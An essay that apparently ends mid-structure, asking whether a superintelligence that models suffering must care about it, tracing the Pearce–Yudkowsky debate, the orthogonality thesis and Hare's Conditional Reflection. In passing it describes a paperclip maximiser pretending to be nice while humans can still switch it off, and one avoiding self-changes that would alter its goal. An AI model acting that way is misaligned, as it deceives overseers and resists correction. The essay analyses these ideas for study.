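# Would a superintelligence that models other minds in detail have to care about their suffering?

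## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Some philosophers and researchers hold that a sufficiently intelligent AI that fully represented another being's suffering would be unable to go on causing it, while others hold that an AI could understand suffering perfectly and remain indifferent. The dispute took its present form in 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the theory of rational choice. In one of its examples, a diner named Jane doesn't know whether a restaurant's chef is any good, so she orders a hamburger instead of monkfish because a bad hamburger is still edible and bad monkfish is terrible. David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering in all sentient life, objected that Jane was still irrational because she had ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to be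 harmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that there could be powerful minds that know exactly how unhappy they are making people and do not care.

The argument soon turned to whether an imagined AI that wants only paperclips could learn what agony is like and still go on pursuing paperclips. Yudkowsky thought it could. Pearce thought it could not, because he believed that anyone undisturbed by agony has not understood it.

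### Intelligence and final goals

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) listed "scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills" among the fields in which it would excel. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it could do only one thing. Social skill matters most for this question, because a mind cannot outdo the best negotiators and confidence tricksters without a very good model of what people feel and what they will do about it. A superintelligence would therefore know a great deal about pain, at least as an outside observer. The disagreement is over what else comes with that knowledge.

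A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Suppose a cook burns his palm on a hot pan and a colleague runs to the tap to help him. His relief is a final goal of hers if she wants his pain to stop and wants nothing further from it, but only a means if she is helping him so that dinner won't be late.

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom used the example in 2003 to show how arbitrary an AI's goal could be, and how badly a well-meaning team of programmers could go wrong. His AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, without malice toward anyone. In the kitchen example, it would treat the cook's burn if healing his hand would lead to more paperclips. Otherwise it would leave him alone or use him for something else.

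In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim behind the example the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The thesis therefore allows for a very intelligent agent whose final goal is to make paperclips.

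Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry last updated in February 2025, supports the thesis with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would yield and finding plans with a high yield. These are questions of fact, and an agent that acts on the answers without being paid is a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which says that at least one possible design is such an agent, from a strong form, which says that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything in order to keep its goal. The strong form would be false if a mind could stay devoted to paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and if that failure made it less capable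 than a mind doing the same work for pay. Pearce's objection is similar, but it concerns a failure to notice agony rather than pointlessness.

Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The colleague may believe that the cook is in pain, that cold water would help, and even that helping would be good. If Hume was right, she still won't help unless she also wants something that the water would bring about. This would rule out one way that intelligence might lead to kindness, in which great intelligence produces certain beliefs and those beliefs are enough to motivate action.

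Hume's view remains contested, and Bostrom does not rest the thesis on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. Bostrom does not prove any of these possibilities, but an overriding desire is hard to dismiss, since a colleague who is moved by the burn may still finish plating the food.

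The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally, and adds the case of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. The last two exceptions concern goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Making paperclips and relieving pain are not such goals, so these exceptions do little to settle this report's question.

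A more important qualification is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he separates from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and his argument requires only that the man could plan superbly. Similarly, even if there were moral facts that moved everyone who fully grasped them, the thesis would still hold as long as a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

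That concession matters because it allows someone to say that a mind with such a gap should not be called superintelligent. Yudkowsky answers that the name makes no practical difference. If an AI can build Dyson spheres, which are structures around a star that capture its energy, defining intelligence to exclude it does not make it less powerful. He is right about behaviour, but his answer does not show that a mind could have the gap without losing any ability.

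### Four things called empathy

People who say that an AI would have empathy may mean any of four different things: that it could predict another mind, that it would feel what that mind feels, that it would be motivated to act for that mind's sake, or that it would treat that mind well.

The colleague sees the palm touch the metal and knows that the cook will snatch it back, swear, look for cold water and be wary of pans for a week. She could also guess how he will describe the pain if asked. She has some predictive understanding of the cook. Complete predictive understanding would mean knowing how a mind works well enough to foresee everything it will do and report. A thief could know just as much as the colleague and use that knowledge to pick a good moment to take the cook's wallet.

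She may also wince and feel a twinge in her own palm. This is affect sharing, which means feeling something like another's emotion because the other has it. It differs from experiential understanding, which means knowing what a state feels like by having that state or one like it. A colleague who burned her own hand last year has experiential understanding of burns whether or not she feels anything now.

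Concern means being motivated to improve another's condition for the other's sake. The colleague can wince at the cook's pain without being concerned for him. If the twinge in her own palm is bothering her, she can get rid of it by looking away or leaving the kitchen, which does nothing for the cook. If she is concerned for him, she wants his hand to stop hurting, and leaving won't achieve that.

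Concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting well. When a cook burns his hand, a caring colleague may rub butter into the burn, which does no good, or may abandon a pan of hot oil that then scalds somebody else. A bored first-aider who dislikes the cook may hold his hand under cool running water for the full recommended time because the job requires it. An AI could likewise behave well without concern. Yudkowsky counts "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies open to a paperclip maximiser, so good conduct while humans can still switch an AI off is weak evidence about its final goal.

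These cases rule out any argument that establishes one kind of empathy and then assumes another, such as expecting mercy from an AI because it is good at predicting people's distress. They don't show that the four kinds can occur separately in every possible mind. Different concepts sometimes apply to exactly the same things. For example, every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, even though sides are not angles. Pearce could accept every case in the kitchen and reply that the thief only partly understood the burn.

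### Three strengths of "bound to"

The claim that a superintelligence would be bound to care can also mean three different things. The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that no possible mind could model the cook's pain completely and stay indifferent to it. The likelihood claim is that the minds people actually build will probably come to care, because the efficient ways of building a mind that predicts others also tend to produce care. The weakest version, the achievability claim, is that designers who set out to make an AI care about the cook could succeed, perhaps by using its detailed model of his pain.

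A single coherent counterexample would refute the necessity claim, and the orthogonality thesis in effect asserts only that counterexamples exist. Yudkowsky says the thesis concerns "at least one possible agent", not every architecture or every way of constructing agents. Refuting the necessity claim therefore would not refute the other two claims, which concern whether most of the minds that get built will be indifferent and whether anyone can build one that isn't.

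*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending only the possibility of an unfriendly AI and then speaking as though they had shown it to be likely, or even nearly certain. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one informal poll that the essay reports, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals; under a different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are too small and too sensitive to wording to show how common the mistake is, but the logical point does not depend on them. Arguments for possibility have, in the essay's words, "virtually no bearing on the evidential thesis", which is the claim about what to expect in practice.

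The likelihood claim depends on how minds work and how engineers build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests several ways it could be true. It might be impossible, or much harder, to model social behaviour without some genuine sense of social responsibility. Complex behaviour might require consciousness, and consciousness might bring a drive towards happiness. Or the easiest way to build a capable AI might be to copy an evolved brain, including its motives. The essay doesn't assign a probability to any of these. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the related suggestion that care for sentient life might emerge from efficient modelling. In the kitchen example, this would mean that the most efficient way for the colleague to predict the cook is to use the same machinery that handles her own burns, and that this machinery also sends her to the tap.

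Bostrom thinks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. If so, intelligence and goals are not independent in practice, and a superintelligence is less likely to have human-like values such as concern for suffering.

The orthogonality thesis is, if anything, encouraging about whether people could build a superintelligence that cares about others. If almost any goal can accompany great intelligence, then so can concern for others, and Yudkowsky concludes that people could build a nice AI. He adds that they could also try and fail, and that the AI would not then decide to be nice. In 2003 Bostrom recommended that designers give a superintelligence philanthropic values from the start, with a significant share of the benefits going to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. By 2012 he was warning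 that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence.

### From a model of pain to good conduct

The hope that understanding will make an AI kind depends on several separate assumptions. The first is that modelling a feeling leads to having it. A complete model of a person's pain might have to contain pain, or something like it, or it might only represent the pain, as a weather model represents rain without producing any.

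The next step in the argument is from having the feeling to being motivated by it. Pain might motivate whatever feels it, or the motive might come from separate machinery that a designer could leave out. Even if pain does bring a motive, that motive might arise only inside the AI's model of the cook. If the AI sandboxes the model, so that its outputs inform predictions but cannot change the AI's goal or directly drive action, the motive might never reach the AI's decisions. A motive that does reach them might be a desire to end the AI's own discomfort rather than concern for the cook.

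The last link is between being moved by the cook's pain and acting well. The motive has to be strong enough to compete with the AI's other goals, and it has to lead the AI to choose a remedy that is good for the cook. The colleague can run the tap or leave the room. A superintelligence that wanted to end the pain would have many more ways to do it, including some that the cook would refuse.

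## The argument that fully understanding suffering means caring about it

The best-developed case for the necessity claim is Pearce's. A year before the LessWrong exchange, Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argued that a mind able to grasp every point of view could not wantonly hurt anyone. He defended the idea in the 2013 thread, and HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his comments. Pearce doesn't lay the argument out in steps, but the chapter and the comments together contain these:

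1. What it is like to be in agony is a fact about the world, as objective as any fact of physics.
2. A mind that cannot grasp facts of this kind is ignorant of something basic, so it is not fully superintelligent.
3. To represent agony adequately, a mind has to have agony, or something very like it.
4. Having agony moves any mind to try to end it.
5. So a fully superintelligent mind would try to end the agony of others.

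The claim about facts depends on Pearce's assumption that every mental state is identical with some physical state. If that is right, the cook's pain happens at a place and a time like everything else in nature, and a complete science would have to cover it. He concludes that a mind ignorant of other beings' experiences could no more be superintelligent than a mind ignorant of the second law of thermodynamics.

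Pearce calls a mind without this ignorance a full-spectrum superintelligence. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he described it as having "a seamless mastery of the formal and subjective properties of mind". The formal properties are what an outside observer could write down, such as which of the cook's nerves fire and what he says next. The subjective properties are what the burn is like for him. In 2012 Pearce gave six provisional requirements for such a mind, only one of which is the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure. The others are combining sights and sounds into a single experienced world, having a unified self, reading other minds, telling the important from the trivial, and reasoning within many kinds of consciousness, including dreams and a bat's echolocation. These requirements go far beyond the usual definition of superintelligence.

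Pearce judges minds by their "representational adequacy", meaning how completely they capture what they represent. A perfectly adequate representation of the cook would include every fact about him from the outside and every fact about what it is like to be him. Pearce thinks no amount of outside knowledge can reveal what it is like to be him, just as a person blind from birth can study light for a lifetime without learning what it is like to see. He concludes that anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter has not adequately represented it.

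In a comment from the thread, reprinted by HedWeb, Pearce applied this standard to people who enjoy watching others squirm. He said that anyone who finds another's panic at all enjoyable has misrepresented it, because the onlooker's own pleasure distorts the representation. The example doesn't support him much. A bully usually knows that panic is unpleasant for his victim, and often enjoys it for that reason. Pearce can reply that the bully's knowledge is incomplete until he feels the panic himself, but the example was meant to support that premise.

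Pearce uses the example of a hand in a fire to explain why agony would motivate any being that feels it. People pull the hand out without first working out whether what is the case can imply what ought to be. He says they do this because the thought "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state" is built into the experience.

That would explain why a mind tries to end its own agony, but the conclusion is about other people's agony, and Pearce acknowledges the gap. He warns that even if every individual seeks happiness, they don't necessarily seek it for everyone, and gives Genghis Khan as an example. To close the gap, he argues that each creature's sense of being the centre of the world is an illusion, which a full-spectrum superintelligence would not share. He offers mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel on their own bodies what they see happen to someone else, as a hint of what such a mind would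 be like.

Pearce accepts that a powerful AI might not be kind. He says people might program an unfeeling machine to turn the world's matter into "utilitronium", which is matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, or into "dolorium", which would produce suffering instead. The machine would not understand why either matters. In the thread he added that "narrow" superintelligences might turn cows and humans into paperclips. He also doubts that digital computers will ever be conscious in any interesting way, because he suspects that unified experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. He admits that this is "not a mainstream view". He expects full-spectrum superintelligences to be humanity's descendants, with redesigned genes and brains. Even if his argument is sound, then, it gives no reason to expect an unfeeling AI to care about suffering, and he thinks AIs running on ordinary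 computer chips will probably be unfeeling.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky began by describing how someone would build a paperclip maximiser. The designer gives it a good model of which actions lead to which states of the world, and it improves the model by favouring simple hypotheses and revising them in light of evidence. It always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it applies the same rule when deciding whether to change its own design. Nothing here involves pleasure or pain, and Yudkowsky thinks the machine would have neither. To rule out such a machine, Pearce would have to show that a superintelligence could not calculate how many paperclips an action leads to, or could not search for actions that lead to many. If it can do both, an engineer can connect the calculation to its motors so that it takes those actions.

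The paperclip maximiser could still know everything about happiness that affects the number of paperclips. In Yudkowsky's account, a human brain contains a model of itself, and people can't examine some parts of that model by introspection. When Pearce feels happy, one of these parts works as an instruction to want more happiness, but he notices only that happiness seems compelling. The maximiser could trace this whole process. It would know exactly how much Pearce wants happiness and why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe, and it could predict everything he did later. But it would have no circuits of its own that carry out the instruction, so it would be neither happy nor sympathetic.

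Yudkowsky objects to calling indifference to suffering a lack of knowledge. He argues that knowing something, in the usual sense, means narrowing down the ways the world might be until one's beliefs match the way it is. Learning from evidence gives this kind of knowledge, because evidence counts against hypotheses that predicted it badly. If "knowing happiness" also means rebuilding oneself to obey another mind's impulses, an agent can't get it just by learning from evidence, since ruling out a hypothesis is a different process from installing a motive. Pearce therefore can't assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it along the way.

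Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. When people imagine a mind that knows what happiness is, they draw on their own memories of happiness, which include the pull it has for them. If they try to imagine the mind without that pull, it seems not to fully understand happiness. He said he had felt the same way in 1996 and rejected the view in 2003, once he thought he understood where the feeling came from. His account of the hidden instruction is speculative, and he allowed that its details could be wrong. But he thought that people who don't know why happiness feels so compelling should at least not be confident that it would compel every possible mind.

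Another participant objected that the machine might work out how creatures respond to injury without knowing that pain hurts. That may be so, but it wouldn't change what the machine does. A complete predictive model has to include any effect the hurting has on the cook's behaviour, and if it has none, the machine can leave it out and still predict him perfectly. Yudkowsky also claimed that there would be nothing left for the machine to understand. His argument doesn't establish that, since a machine could predict every word the cook says about his burn and still not know what a burn feels like. But he doesn't need this stronger claim to show that such a machine could pursue paperclips effectively.

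### The paperclip lover's joy

If fully understanding a feeling means being moved by it, the same should be true of feelings other than pain. One commenter answered Pearce by saying that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips has failed to understand their appeal. Yudkowsky made the point more carefully by imagining a conscious paperclip maximiser whose feelings urge it to make paperclips above all else. By Pearce's standard, nobody could know what it is like to be this creature without also being compelled to give up everything else for paperclips.

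The objection requires only that a paperclip maximiser could feel something about paperclips, though several participants correctly pointed out that it need not. Another participant suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder as a human analogy. A patient may feel driven to wash his hands repeatedly, and by Pearce's standard a psychiatrist who fully understood the compulsion would have to start doing the same.

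One of Pearce's answers was that pure bliss has no essential connection with paperclips. He was replying to the commenter shminux, who had asked whether humans would have to devote themselves to making paperclips if they found that doing so gave the ultimate bliss. This is a good answer to shminux's version, because a woman who understands her brother's delight in stamps may want him to be delighted without wanting any stamps herself. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's version, in which the creature has an urge to make paperclips and doesn't just get pleasure from them.

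In a longer answer, also in the comments that HedWeb reprints, Pearce describes a human "paperclip fetishist". Scientists might make a man value paperclips above everything by conditioning him or putting electrodes in the reward centres of his brain. If they then gave him drugs that block dopamine and opioids, paperclips would lose their appeal. An intelligent fetishist would eventually learn some neuroscience and realise that the value he saw in paperclips came from his own reward system. Pearce argues that agony is different because it is bad in itself. He asked, "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" Hedonic tone is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. His slides, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, also state that without pleasure and pain "nothing inherently matters".

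The word "matter" has two senses. Something can matter to a being by making it feel good or bad, and almost by definition, nothing matters in this sense without pleasure or pain. Something can also matter to an agent because the agent steers towards it, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Pearce concedes in the 2012 chapter that a programmed goal can play a role "functionally analogous to importance" in an unfeeling computer. What a superintelligence will do depends on what it steers towards, but Pearce's answer supports a conclusion only about what can feel good or bad.

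The story of the fetishist has a similar weakness. Blocking dopamine and opioids changes what the man wants because human desire depends on these chemicals, but a machine that ranks actions by expected paperclips has no such system to block. Learning where a desire comes from also doesn't necessarily remove it. Parents who read that hormones strengthen their attachment to a baby don't usually become less attached. Pearce himself mentioned in the thread that boosting dopamine while disabling the opioid pathways can produce desire without pleasure, which suggests that even a brain can have an urge that doesn't depend on pleasure.

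He also considered a mind with two separate scales of felt value, one running from agony to bliss and the other concerned with paperclips. He could not say how such a mind would choose between them, and wrote "OK, I'm floundering here". His best guess was that nature has only one scale of felt value, and that even a paperclip maximiser could not be indifferent to agony after experiencing it. But a mind that is not indifferent to agony can still continue what it is doing. One commenter observed that people often accept suffering for something they value more, and a paperclip maximiser might do the same.

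Pearce's standard also has an awkward consequence when feelings conflict. A mind that fully understood both a torturer and his victim would feel the torturer's pleasure and the victim's agony, and both would move it. Pearce would say that the agony is stronger and so counts for more, since he calls the pleasure-pain axis "the world's inbuilt metric" of significance. But this doesn't explain why a mind that knew exactly how strong each feeling was would have to weigh them by strength alone, rather than count its own feelings double. Pearce's answer again depends on the claim that putting oneself first is an illusion.

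### Whether the dispute is about a word

The participant ArisKatsaris thought that people who build empathy into the meaning of "understanding" disagreed with everyone else only about the word's meaning. Pearce replied that understanding what it is like to be a bat means knowing how echolocation feels, which someone can't learn from a formal model. This reply is reasonable, but it also shows that the two sides were using "understanding" differently.

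Pearce told Yudkowsky that he had first assumed the paperclip maximiser was an unconscious machine. He was then confused by the suggestion that it could understand first-person states. Yudkowsky meant predictive understanding, but Pearce took him to mean experiential understanding. Distinguishing the two removes much of their disagreement about the unconscious machine. Both think it could exist and be extremely dangerous, and neither thinks it would feel what its victims feel.

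The dispute is therefore partly about a word, but the two sides would still disagree on two points if they agreed on its meaning. Pearce thinks a mind that had experienced agony could not go on causing it in order to make paperclips, and his opponents think it could. One of them argued that a mind could predict another and know what its experiences are like without sympathising with it. Pearce also thinks a mind without experiential understanding would be less capable in some ways, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it would lack nothing it needed to get what it wants.

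The claim that every superintelligence must care has a problem under both readings of "understand". Predictive understanding doesn't imply caring, because an agent can use a perfect forecast of someone's pain for any purpose. Experiential understanding may lead to caring, provided that agony motivates every mind that feels it and that this motivation extends to the agony of others. But a superintelligence in the ordinary sense need not acquire experiential understanding.

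The commenter wedrifid said that a paperclip maximiser could in principle imagine a creature with pleasure and pain. Pearce objected that someone building a perpetual motion machine "could" also learn the second law of thermodynamics, but would stop building once he actually grasped it. The comparison doesn't support Pearce's conclusion, because the inventor stops when he learns that he can't have the working machine he wants. A paperclip maximiser could learn all about agony without finding any reason to think its factories would fail. Pearce added that unbearable agony would stop the paperclip maximiser too. It might, but it could do so as a power cut would, without giving the machine any reason to care about humans.

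Pearce's argument gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to avoid experiential understanding. The maximiser judges changes to itself by how many paperclips they will lead to, and an experience that made it lose interest in paperclips would lead to far fewer. The more confident it was that feeling agony would make it care about suffering, the more reason it would have to rely on prediction alone. It might still have the experience by accident before it knew what to expect, as Pearce imagines, or its designers might give it the experience deliberately. Some superintelligences could come to care in these ways even if others never did.

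If predicting a person accurately always meant having that person's experiences, a superintelligence could not predict suffering accurately without feeling it. The commenter Kawoomba argued that a paperclip maximiser able to model a person almost perfectly would contain a part that worked just as the person does, and that this part would feel pain if the person did. One reply compared this with Goodstein sequences, which are lists of whole numbers that follow a fixed rule and can grow enormously but always end at zero. A program that simply printed zero would give the same answer as one that worked through the sequence and reported its last number, so getting the right answer doesn't always require going through the process that produced it. Nobody knows how far such shortcuts could go in predicting a whole person, however, and an AI that needed very detailed predictions might have to reproduce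 much of what happens in a brain.

### What a mind without experience could not do

Pearce's argument would apply more widely if an unfeeling mind were bad at something that a superintelligence needs to do well. An AI trying to improve itself might then have a practical reason to become a mind that feels. The most obvious such task is predicting people. Pearce argues that an AI could not do this from physics alone, because solving the equations for every particle in a human being would take longer than the age of the universe. He accepts that predicting a simple habit, such as Fred's walk to the bus stop, doesn't require a theory of consciousness. But he thinks that to surpass humans in every important field, an AI would have to understand how people think and talk about their experiences.

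This overlooks the methods in between. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting someone by treating them as having beliefs and desires. Pearce says in his slides that an AI unable to do this would be a "crippled intelligence", and he is probably right. But an AI could represent a person's beliefs and desires without sharing their feelings. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn that bright light makes migraines worse and predict that a patient will draw the curtains. Gordon Worley made a related objection in a 2019 comment on an excerpt from Pearce's chapter *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* He thought the argument depends on a superintelligence modelling others as humans do, by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves, and he saw no reason to expect empathy otherwise.

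Pearce wrote in 2012 that there was no evidence that digital computers could understand how people think and talk about consciousness. Language models trained on human writing now discuss pain and consciousness fluently. This shows that a computer can learn a great deal about how people describe their experiences without simulating every atom in a brain, though it doesn't show whether the models feel anything.

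Pearce also points out that people can hear a prediction about themselves and deliberately make it false, which is a problem for any forecaster, including one that feels everything they feel. But he says his case for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive", since people might train artificial neural networks to manipulate others on their behalf. He recommends staying agnostic about whether unfeeling machines will ever match humans at reading minds.

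Elsewhere in the thread he suggested that highly social beings would understand a paperclip maximiser better than it understood them. A commenter responded by imagining a maximiser that is hopeless with machinery but serves as a village's psychotherapist and life coach. In return for its good advice, the villagers make it paperclips by hand out of wire. The story illustrates that skill with people can serve any goal. It doesn't show that an unfeeling mind could acquire that skill, because the commenter assumes the maximiser already has it.

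A more plausible candidate is the study of experience itself. Pearce describes a tribe whose members are all blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences. He becomes convinced that they are important, but he cannot explain them to the others, who think he has gone mad. An unfeeling AI would be like the rest of the tribe with respect to every experience. In the comments on Pearce's excerpt, algekalipso concluded that such an AI might take over the world and still be unable to investigate the many kinds of experience that evolution has never used.

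It could do some of this work indirectly. It could give a new drug to volunteers, record their words and behaviour, and learn to predict what the next volunteers would say. But it would have no experience of its own to compare with their reports, and it might not know which questions were worth asking. This would rarely matter to a paperclip maximiser unless some unfamiliar state of consciousness turned out to be useful for solving problems. Even then, it would have a reason to acquire only that state, not anyone's agony.

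The limitation would be more serious for an AI built to reduce suffering. It would have to judge whether an insect suffers, or whether a program that prints cries of pain does, and it might not be able to tell from their behaviour. Having felt pain might help it know what to look for, although humans have all felt pain and still disagree about insects. An unfeeling AI would therefore have little use for the ability it most clearly lacks unless it already had some reason to care what others feel.

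## Whether a feeling of pain carries its own motive

Three decades before Pearce, the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that nobody can fully understand another person's suffering without coming to want something as a result. He based this argument on the meanings of the words "I" and "ought" rather than on a theory of consciousness.

### Hare's principle

Hare wrote that he could not know the extent and quality of other people's suffering "without having equal motivations with regard to what should happen to me" if he were in their places and had their preferences. He made the same claim about all preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named the principle Conditional Reflection. As Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) states it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, insofar as a person fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case,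 she must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength.

Suppose the colleague in the kitchen knows that if she were the cook, with his burned palm and his loathing of the pain, she would desperately want cold water. Hare concludes that she must already want, just as strongly, to get cold water if she is ever in exactly that position. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a defence of Hare, Daniel Elstein (2013) writes this step as a move from *p > pref(x)* to *pref(p > x)*, where *p* is her being in the cook's position and *x* is her getting the water. The first formula describes a preference she would have, and the second describes a preference she has now.

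Hare began with suffering because its link to motive is most plausible. People who are suffering want it to stop, and those who expect to suffer usually want to avoid it. He explained this by claiming that "I" is not a purely descriptive word. Someone who thinks of tomorrow's dental patient as "me" already sides with that patient's wish to avoid pain. Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen explains in *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993) that Hare thought calling a person "I" expresses a special concern for satisfying that person's preferences.

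Hare's principle treats strange preferences the same way as ordinary ones. A woman who fully represented Yudkowsky's conscious paperclip maximiser would come to want there to be paperclips in the imagined case where she was that creature. Pearce's standard seemed to require her to start making them, but Hare's principle doesn't, because her new preference concerns only the imagined case. For the same reason, though, the colleague's new preference doesn't yet make her go to the tap.

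### Whether the knowledge brings the preference

Many philosophers have doubted the principle, and Elstein counts Gibbard among them. Gibbard's doubt probably doesn't come from misreading Hare, since Hare wrote that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Steven Daskal, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, 2019).

Counterexamples are easy to find. A man may know that he would want heroin if he were a willing addict, and still hope that nobody would give him any. Rabinowicz points out that knowing one would enjoy causing pain as a sadist doesn't make one want to cause pain in that case. Elstein answers by restricting the principle to preferences that the person doesn't consider mistaken or irrational. Someone who imagines liking strawberry ice cream best but asking for the chocolate tub by mistake now wants to get the strawberry in that case.

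The restriction barely weakens the argument about agony, because the cook's wish for cold water doesn't rest on a mistake. Nor could a paperclip maximiser dismiss the wish as mistaken merely because it differs from its own, since Elstein says a difference isn't enough. But he also says that people normally adopt the preferences they would have in an imagined case because thinking of someone as "I" means taking that person's interests as their own. A paperclip maximiser has no such attachment even to its present self, since it would let someone melt it down if the metal made enough paperclips.

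Rønnow-Rasmussen raises a related objection, which he credits to Ingmar Persson. Even if the ordinary word "I" expresses concern, a speaker could adopt a purely descriptive "I" that refers to the same person and expresses none. Hare could not easily object, since he had argued elsewhere that people can always drop a word's evaluative meaning and keep using it descriptively. A machine might use the descriptive "I" from the start. It could then work out that it would want cold water if it were the cook, without coming to want anything new.

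Rabinowicz suggests treating the principle as a requirement of rationality for people who are well integrated and confident in their own preferences, instead of as a truth about concepts. This version is more believable but much weaker. It may require an agent that already cares about itself to care about itself in imagined cases too, but it implies nothing about an agent whose final goal leaves out its own welfare.

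### From an imagined case to the actual person

If Hare was right, the colleague now wants cold water in the case where she is the cook. But she is not the cook, so she can leave him at the stove without frustrating that preference. G. F. Schueler and Persson both noticed this gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem.

In his example, a teacher would like to cycle to a meeting, but two students, John and Mary, are waiting for him and would prefer that he drive. The teacher's preference for cycling has a strength of +4, and the students' preferences have strengths of −3 and −2. By imagining himself as each student, the teacher acquires a preference of −3 about the case in which he is John and −2 about the case in which he is Mary. But he is neither student, so cycling satisfies his preference about the actual case without frustrating his preferences about the imaginary ones.

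Hare answered that moral judgements are universalizable: anyone who judges an act right in one situation must judge it right in every situation exactly like it, whoever occupies each role. If the teacher thinks he ought to cycle, he must also accept that the teacher ought to cycle in the case where he himself is John. He then has to weigh his preference for cycling against the opposing preference he acquired by imagining John's position, and the stronger one determines his judgement. Elstein thinks Schueler's criticism overlooks this step.

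Persson showed that the method goes wrong with two students. The teacher's preference for cycling (4) outweighs John's preference for driving (3) in one imagined case and Mary's (2) in the other, so he cycles, although the students' preferences add up to 5. This is a problem for Hare, who as a utilitarian needed the total to count. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the teacher should change his three preferences as little as possible until they are all the same. If he measures the change as straight-line distance, he ends up at their average, −1/3, and drives. But the result can depend on the measure. With preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act, whereas minimising the sum of the absolute changes gives 0, which is neutral. Elstein instead carries each preference back to the actual situation and adds them there, which gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the teacher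 again drives.

These repairs all assume that the teacher is trying to reach a moral judgement. Elstein, who defends Hare, calls it "an absurd conclusion" that merely understanding what preferences are requires anyone to be a utilitarian. He therefore looks for a separate reason to universalize and argues, following Kant, that no agent can avoid doing so.

If Hare is right, a superintelligence would also have to universalize. A paperclip maximiser could easily do this, because "Everyone ought to bring about as many paperclips as possible" names no individual, and the maximiser could accept it for every role, including the cook's. Hare would reply that once the maximiser fully imagined being the cook, it would acquire an opposing preference as strong as the cook's. That reply depends on Conditional Reflection, and a mind without self-concern has no evident reason to satisfy that principle.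 Even if the maximiser did satisfy it, the cook's preference would prevail only if it was stronger than the maximiser's desire for paperclips.

### Royce on sharing another's will

Hare's problem arises because the colleague and the cook are two people with two sets of wants. Almost a century earlier, the American philosopher Josiah Royce had argued in *The Moral Insight*, a chapter of an 1885 book, that anyone who fully realised what another person wanted would want it too. He began with a moral sceptic who cannot choose between conflicting aims. Royce thought the sceptic was torn only because he had taken both aims into his own mind and begun to will each of them. On this view, the sceptic's doubt is an unfinished act, which he can finish only by looking for a way of acting that serves both aims.

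Royce saw selfishness as a failure of the same kind of realisation. Selfish people treat a neighbour's pain as "something far easier to bear" than their own, as though the neighbour were slightly less alive. When they grasp that his pain is as real as their own, they resolve to act as if one being had to live both lives. Royce admitted that the insight soon fades and people return to their old habits.

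That admission gives Royce a good answer to the objection that some well-informed people are callous. Their realisation may be brief and partial, whereas a superintelligence might hold everyone's pain in mind at once and never forget it. He was surely right that much callousness comes from failing to picture other people's lives vividly. But a woman can be fully aware that her rival for a job will be as disappointed as she would be, and still apply because she wants the job. A chess player likewise has to work out what his opponent is aiming at, often in more detail than the opponent has, and this doesn't make him want to lose.

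### Schopenhauer and the separate self

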